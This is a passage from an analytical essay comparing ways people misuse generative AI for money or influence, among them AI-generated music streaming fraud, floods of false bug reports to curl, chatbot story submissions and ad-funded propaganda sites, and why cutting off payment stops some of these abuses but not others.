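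The growth figures come from the list's launch announcement, so it is too early to say whether the list has worked. NewsGuard also sells access to it. But an earlier finding suggests that advertising companies could do a great deal if they wanted to. In NewsGuard's 2023 sample, Google Ads served 356 of the 393 adverts, so one company could have stopped payment for about 90% of them. NewsGuard found those adverts on only 55 of the 217 sites, so blocking them might not have affected the other 162 much.

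### How much is for money, and how much skill it takes

Making money seems to be the usual motive for the sites in NewsGuard's database, but it isn't the only one. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. At most 88% of the sites can therefore be purely commercial, and the true share is probably lower because the database also includes sites tied to other hostile governments.

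This proportion does not apply to AI misuse as a whole. A magazine counts its submissions because someone has to read them, while the victim of a private scam may never report it or know that AI was involved. Any comparison based on organisations that receive large amounts of material will contain many attempts to get paid by them.

The same cases show that a model often needs very little capability to be misused for profit, or in the hope of it. Smith's supplier was selling songs before its system could generate vocals. Early ChatGPT's output rarely fooled Clarke, but it looked enough like a story to take up an editor's time. The invented reports that overwhelmed curl only had to look plausible until somebody tested them.

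At curl, more capable AI replaced many false reports with accurate ones, and a reporter could produce a working demonstration of a flaw with a prompt or two, but the maintainers were just as busy. Testing whether a new model can do expert work would not have predicted the earlier flood of false reports, because the submitters did not need their reports to be correct.

Model capability may matter more when the check is strict. A fraudster can already get a bad song past a bot, but a fake bug report has to convince a developer who runs the code. If a model can reliably do the work required to pass, the payer may get what it wanted to buy. It then has to decide how many items it can use and what they are worth.

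### Was this just click fraud?

AI was arguably a minor part of Smith's scheme. The royalties came from fake plays by bots, which were running before he used AI songs, and a Danish man committed a similar fraud with only 689 tracks. On Deezer, most fake plays are of music that is not fully AI-generated. Faking clicks for money is much older than generative AI, although GZERO Media's *The $10 million Spotify scam* called the case a sign of an emerging type of fraud.

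Venable argues that home recording and cheap distribution had already filled streaming services with more music than people could hear, and that the harm comes when someone combines automated songs with automated listening.

The click-fraud view is right about what makes the conduct fraudulent, but it understates how much AI helped Smith. At $50 a track, 200,000 human-made songs would have cost $10 million, more than he forfeited. With fewer songs, each one would have been easier to notice. AI was not necessary for the fraud itself, but it made a large scheme cheaper to run and harder to detect.

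The role of AI also varied in the other cases. Clarkesworld received plagiarised stories before it received chatbot-written ones, and Amazon already had a limit on new titles, which it later lowered. The false reports sent to Curl depended much more on AI, because most people who had found nothing to report would not have thought it worth the time to write hundreds of detailed, technical reports by hand.

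### Where the comparison breaks down

Music has a large advantage in fighting fraud because a central payer, the streaming service, can withhold the money without finding the operator. When a scam victim sends money directly to a criminal, no central payer holds the money first. A bank may be able to stop the payment, but the customer appears to have authorised it.

Withholding money also doesn't stop people who aren't trying to make a profit. Storm-1516's websites can keep publishing without adverts as long as someone else pays for them. NewsGuard describes how Russian state media repeated another site's false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Cutting off that site's advertising afterwards would not have changed the minds of people who believed the story.

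Streaming services log the time, account and device of every play. When they discover a new pattern, they can search for it in any old records they have kept. A company that sells a text generator can see what a customer asks it to write but may not know where the text goes, and it sees nothing if the customer runs a model on a private computer. This makes many other kinds of misuse hard to measure, and it is even harder to calculate what share of them a defence prevented.

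The losses in music are also financial, small for most victims and at least partly reversible. A service that wrongly withholds royalties can pay them later. Curl can't dismiss a suspicious report as easily, because ignoring a real vulnerability could leave its users open to attack. Some other uses of AI can cause physical injury or permanently expose private information. A defence that works only after hundreds of attempts would come too late to prevent such harms.

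Music fraud needs many attempts. At $40 a song, Smith had to use about 200,000 songs to collect $8 million, and the size of the catalogue eventually made the MLC suspicious. A criminal who makes $100,000 from each successful deception would need only 80 successes to collect as much. Upload limits and thresholds for small payments would barely affect that person, who has no reason to produce work in bulk and can spend time on each victim.
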